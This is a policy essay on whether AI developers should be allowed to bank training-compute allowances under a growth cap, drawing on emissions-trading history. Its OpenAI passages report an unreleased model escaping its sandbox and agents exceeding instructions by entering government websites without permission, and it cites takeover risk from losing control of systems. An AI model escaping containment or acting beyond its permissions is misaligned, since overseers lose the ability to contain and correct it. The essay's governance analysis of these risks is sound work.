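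Suppose a growth cap covers only American developers, and all of them save their allowances. A foreign rival starts 0.25 OOM behind and grows by 0.5 OOM a year. By year 3 it has reached 1.25 OOM, above the pooled model's 0.91. Neither the saved allowances nor a ban on banking would then affect the frontier. The rival would probably grow more slowly, since Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models and methods. But the objection is sound wherever a cap leaves out a developer who can reach the frontier, and in that case the cap fails to limit frontier capability with or without banking.

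Even so, a developer that used its banked allowances to catch up with the leaders might add to the danger without moving the frontier. In the AI Futures Project's example, each company adds its own risk because each could lose control of its own systems. At 1% a month per company, the combined chance of a takeover would pass 40% after 17 months with three companies and after ten months with five.

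## The case for allowing banking, and rules that would prevent the jump

The simplest way to prevent a jump from saved allowances is to make allowances expire at the end of each year. But emissions regulators had good reasons for allowing banking, and some of them also apply to AI training.

### What banking did for emissions markets

In *The design of environmental markets*, Schmalensee and Stavins (2017) reviewed seven American and European trading schemes. When the United States capped sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power stations in 1995, owners cut emissions faster than expected to save allowances for later years, when the cap would be tighter. Banking accounted for more than half of the money the scheme saved. In the 1980s, banked credits also encouraged American oil refiners to take lead out of petrol early.

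Prices were less stable where firms could not save allowances. The European Union did not let firms carry carbon dioxide allowances out of its pilot phase, and their price fell to zero as the phase ended in 2007. In Southern California, where credits expired, the price soared during the electricity crisis partly because firms had no saved credits to use.

The sulphur dioxide scheme is also the best evidence against the fear of a sudden spike. *The efficiency and robustness of allowance banking in the U.S. Acid Rain Program* (Ellerman and Montero, 2005) compared the scheme's first eight years with a model of efficient banking and found that firms had saved a reasonable number of permits, although many people thought they had saved far too many. The 2007 version of the paper concludes that the scheme's record does not support the worry that firms will use all their banked permits at once.

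Power stations have a financial reason to spread emissions out. Suppose a station would emit 100 tons in each of two years without controls, holds 100 allowances in total, and pays q² dollars to remove q tons in a year. Removing 50 tons each year costs $5,000. Removing all 100 in the first year, which would bunch its emissions in the second, costs $10,000.

An AI developer may have the opposite incentive. With 8.08 units of saved and current allowance, it could train two models of 4.04 units, each about level with a rival's 3.98, or one model about twice the size of the rival's. If customers pay much more for the best model than for an equal one, the single large run is worth more. But a developer that released nothing for two years while it saved would lose customers, so most developers would probably save only part of their allowances. We can't tell from the sulphur dioxide record which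 incentive would be stronger. Ellerman and Montero attribute the scheme's resilience to firms' early forecasting errors, which was part of its success, to design features that no other scheme shared.

### Use it or lose it

If allowances expire at the end of each year, a developer that has 1.58 units but needs only 1.2 for its year 1 model may as well sell the other 0.38 or make the model larger. Banking would give it a reason to save those units instead.

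The pressure to use allowances before they expire is often weak. Under a loose cap, the cost of chips and electricity limits the size of a training run, and an expiring allowance does not reduce that cost. Under a tight cap, competition pushes developers up to the limit whether or not they can save allowances. A government that set a schedule of caps has also accepted models of the size the schedule permits. Expiry matters most to a developer that is undecided about a training run, especially one with doubts about safety.

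OpenAI faced such doubts in 2026. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed computer environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason: early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in the company's safety framework.

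*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that in late September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The company had just disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks but didn't meet the company's standard for avoiding unauthorised behaviour.

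OpenAI later said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", Constantin reported. OpenAI had no training allowance to lose, but if it had held one that expired on 31 December and still needed two months to finish a run, it would have had to resume training by about 1 November. That would have left about five weeks to build safeguards, whereas a single safety project at Anthropic took seven and a half months.

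The three-year example illustrates the penalty. Suppose a developer stops its year 2 run halfway, after using 1.26 of its 2.51 units, and doesn't fix the problem until year 3, when the other 1.26 units have expired. If it finishes the old run out of its year 3 allowance, it has only 2.73 of its 3.98 units left for its next model, which puts that model about ten months behind the permitted path. It could abandon the old run and return to the path at once, but it would have wasted the compute already used and gone a year without a new model to sell.

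A growth cap also reduces how far a developer falls behind when it pauses. If rivals' training runs grow by 0.5 OOM a year, they gain 0.25 OOM during a six-month pause. Under a cap of 0.2 OOM a year, they gain 0.1 OOM. OpenAI similarly argues for shared limits on the grounds that cautious laboratories would otherwise fall behind.

A regulator could remove most of the remaining penalty without allowing general banking by reserving the unused 1.26 units for the interrupted run. The developer could then finish its 2.51-unit model in year 3 and still have 3.98 units for a new one. Neither model would be above the path, so a developer would gain little by inventing a safety problem.

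This reserve wouldn't help a developer that finishes a model, finds it unsafe and discards it. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* would count failed runs towards a company's research cap. If a training allowance worked the same way, a developer with no banked allowance could not train a full-sized replacement until the following year, and would be under pressure to patch the unsafe model and release it. Banked allowance would cover a second attempt, which is a better argument for banking in AI than any from the emissions schemes.

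Governments could also reward caution with money. Bornstein and Bedi's survey of market methods includes a deposit that an AI company would get back with interest if its model caused no safety problems for a set period. A regulator might similarly buy back unused allowances at a fixed price each December. Developers would no longer have to use their allowances or lose them, and the unused allowances would not make any later model larger. But the price would have to be high to influence a leading laboratory, and the government would also pay companies that never meant to train anything.

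### Restraint, prices and waiting

Saving allowances is supposed to bring some restraint until they are used. A power station that saved a sulphur dioxide allowance emitted one ton less that year, whatever other stations did. But a developer's saved allowance lowers frontier capability only if that developer would otherwise have trained the best model. Suppose the leader is on the permitted path, everyone else is 0.3 OOM behind, and the leader saves its allowances for two years. The frontier is then 0.2 OOM lower in year 1 and 0.3 OOM lower in year 2 than it would have been, but in year 3 it jumps by 0.8 OOM.

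Steady prices help a power company decide whether new pollution controls will pay for themselves. AI developers would value steady prices too, because they order data centres years ahead. But in a market with only a few large buyers, prices would be unstable even with banking, because one company's training run could use up most of the supply of allowances.

Schmalensee and Stavins recommend another way of steadying prices, a price collar. The regulator refuses to sell allowances at auction below a minimum price, and sells extra ones from a reserve when the price reaches a maximum. The minimum would suit AI training, but the reserve would raise the cap just when somebody badly wants to exceed it, and the highest bidder might be planning the largest run.

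Banking would also let developers wait for better methods. With better training methods, a developer could use a saved allowance to train a more capable model than was possible when the allowance was issued, but this gain weakens the cap. Better safety methods are worth waiting for, but a developer can wait for them without banking, because next year's allowance will cover a larger model than the one it postponed.

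Governments can also reward safety work directly. The slowdown essay proposes raising the research cap of a company with an approved safety case. Under the AI Futures Project's proposed limit on assessed risk, a company could move faster once it had strong evidence that doing so was safe. In both schemes, the reward depends on evidence of safety rather than on how long the company has held back.

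The remaining case for banking is therefore narrower for AI training than for carbon dioxide. A developer should be able to stop a run without losing its allowance, and to replace a model that turns out to be unsafe. Neither requires a model above the permitted path.

### Rules for a three-year bank

The table shows how several rules would affect the developer that saves its allowances of 1.58 and 2.51 and adds its year 3 allowance of 3.98, for a total of 8.08. The last column shows the largest model it could train if it also bought all the allowances that four equal rivals held.

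| Rule | Largest model in year 3 | Lead over the path in years | With four rivals' allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted banking | 8.08 | 1.5 | 40.4 |
| Allowances last one extra year | 6.49 | 1.1 | 32.5 |
| Two saved allowances for one | 6.03 | 0.9 | 30.1 |
| Allowances expire each year | 3.98 | 0 | 19.9 |
| Savings barred from frontier models | 3.98 | 0 | 19.9 |
| Run ceiling at the permitted path | 3.98 | 0 | 3.98 |

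Only the ceiling on individual training runs would still prevent the jump if a company bought allowances from other companies. With any of the other rules, a regulator would also have to ban transfers or limit how many allowances one company could hold.

### A ceiling on each run

Under a run ceiling set at the permitted path, a developer can use the bank of 8.08 to train two models of 3.98, with 0.12 left over, but not one of 8.08. The developer can train a replacement if the first model fails its safety tests, train both a general model and a specialised one, or use the surplus for experiments.

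The slowdown essay includes a backstop limit on the size of a single training run, meant to stop a company from putting its yearly research budget into one run. The limit would also control what scale alone can achieve in the short term, before a cap on research has had time to take effect. The essay gives no figure, but a limit of a tenth of the yearly cap, the usual share for a final run, would not restrict ordinary runs.

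The backstop would also help against cheating. A company might report some of its research as work for customers. The essay suggests a rough check, in which auditors subtract the compute used to serve customers from all the compute the company owns, but a dishonest company could falsify the figure for customer use. One huge training run would be harder to disguise than many small experiments.

A developer could try to get around the ceiling by training two models of 3.98 units on different data and then merging them. It could average their internal numbers, pass each question to whichever model is better at it, or train one model on the other's outputs. If the merged system gained half as much from the second model's compute as a single run would have, it would perform like a model of 5.97 units, nearly 11 months ahead of the path. Merging can take far less compute than training, so an auditor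 who looked only for large runs would find two lawful ones. Nardo's effective training footprint adds the compute of both models, so the merged system would count as 7.96 units, well over the ceiling.

A developer could get around a ceiling on individual runs as easily as a yearly budget, by continuing to train the same model. Two runs of 3.98 units on that model would each be lawful, so the ceiling has to apply to the total training a model has received. A model that had received 3.98 units by the end of year 3 could then receive only 2.33 more in year 4, when the ceiling would be 6.31.

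That correction creates a new problem, because a developer that keeps extending one model no longer needs most of its allowance. It would use 0.58 units in year 1, 0.93 in year 2 and 1.47 in year 3. It would stay on the path throughout and bank 5.10 units without having held back. Its bank would eventually approach 1.7 times the current year's allowance. The savings would be harmless while the ceiling lasted, but if a later government lifted it, the developer could use them to train a model up to 2.7 times the permitted size.

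Research spending would also get around the ceiling, though to a much smaller extent. If the developer spent the 4.10 units left after a 3.98-unit run in year 3 on experiments, its next model would be about two months ahead of the path, based on the earlier estimate of an 8% gain from research.

Under a ceiling, a company that buys allowances can train more models but not larger ones. With its rivals' savings it could train ten models of 3.98, release the best and leave the rivals with nothing. A government worried about concentrated power would therefore still want to limit purchases.

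### Discounts and expiry dates

The north-eastern states discounted saved nitrogen oxide permits at two for one when the bank was large. If a regulator required d saved allowances for each unit of training, the pooled model's size relative to the path would be

1 + (R − 1) / d

where R is its relative size under unrestricted banking. With R at 2.03 and d at 2, this gives 1.51, or 6.03 units in year 3. To keep the lead below three months, d would have to be more than 8. But the developer that stopped its run halfway would then get only about 0.15 units for its unused 1.26, so the discount would punish the pause that banking was supposed to protect.

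Discounts on saved allowances also do little to offset better training methods. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year and two saved allowances count as one new one, an allowance saved for one year supports as much capability as it would have when new. One saved for two years supports twice as much, and the discount doesn't apply to new allowances bought from rivals.

Even if allowances expired each year, a developer could still overshoot the path by training a model across the new year. It could start the run in late November with its year 2 allowance of 2.51 units and finish in January with its year 3 allowance of 3.98. The resulting model would have 6.49 units of training, putting it a year ahead of the path without any banking. To prevent this, the regulator would have to charge the whole run to a single year.

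Expiry may also make allowances easier to buy. Those that nobody needs become cheap in December, as Europe's emissions permits did at the end of the pilot phase. If four rivals each had 20% of their year 3 allowances left, a fifth developer that hadn't yet used its own could buy them for very little and train a model of 7.17 units. A developer with leftover allowances might also use them before they expire on experiments that make its next model more efficient.

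### Savings for some uses only

A regulator could let developers bank allowances but forbid them to use banked allowances on frontier models. Developers might still use them to serve customers, do safety research or train smaller models. Permission to serve customers would matter only if the scheme also covered inference, because under a scheme that limited only training, developers could already serve customers without an allowance.

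The AI Futures Project has proposed a way to police the safety option, as part of its plan for minimum shares of compute for safety research. The group doubts that regulators could reliably tell safety research from capabilities research, since most projects would be a mixture. It would instead make companies publish the results and code from their safety compute, apart from approved exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. The minimum share would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and move towards 25% once the rules worked. If the rules required too much openness, companies might keep their newest methods out of the experiments to avoid revealing them.

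The same approach could work for savings, but developers could use saved allowances for work that their current allowances would otherwise cover. Suppose a developer's allowance covers all research and comes to 39.8 units in year 3, of which 3.98 normally go to the final run. If safety work takes 6% of research compute, as it did at Anthropic in one week of July 2026, the developer can use its savings for that work. This frees 2.4 units of its current allowance, enough to enlarge the final run to 6.4 units and put it a year ahead of the path. The developer would have followed the rule and done its usual amount of safety research.

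A company could also use work done for customers to train its next model. It might have an outside customer generate training data and sell it back, or it might train on records of customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would forbid both. If developers could use banked allowances for smaller models, one could train a model with 1.99 units, half the permitted size, and later continue training it with a current allowance of 3.98. This would produce a 5.97-unit model unless the regulator counted the model's whole training history.

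### A ceiling with a small bank

The run ceiling keeps the most useful part of banking at the least risk. A developer could save allowances one for one, but the total training of any model, including that of models merged into it, could not exceed the permitted path. A developer that stopped for safety would lose nothing, and one that discarded an unsafe model could train another. The regulator should also limit each developer's savings to about one year's allowance, enough for a full replacement run, and forbid the sale of saved allowances. A future government might abolish the ceiling, so the law could void saved allowances if that happened.

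This works only if the regulator can trace how developers made each model, including any later reinforcement learning, so auditors would need access to the companies' training records. The alternatives also require this tracing. If developers could secretly merge models without loss, a developer that trained every year could combine its models of 1.58, 2.51 and 3.98 units and reach 8.08 without banking. In practice, two models of the same size and design should be easier to merge than three of different ages, so banking would still make evasion easier.

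The choice also depends on danger coming mainly from the most capable model rather than from the number of models just below it. If each additional frontier model carried substantial risk, the second model of 3.98 units would be a serious drawback. Annual expiry with a reserve for interrupted runs would then be safer, although a developer with an unsafe model would have to wait until the next year to replace it.

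A ceiling on the size of training runs would remove developers' main commercial reason to save allowances. They would keep a reserve against accidents and train up to the allowance path in most years, so a government that also wanted lower capability in the meantime would have to set a lower path.
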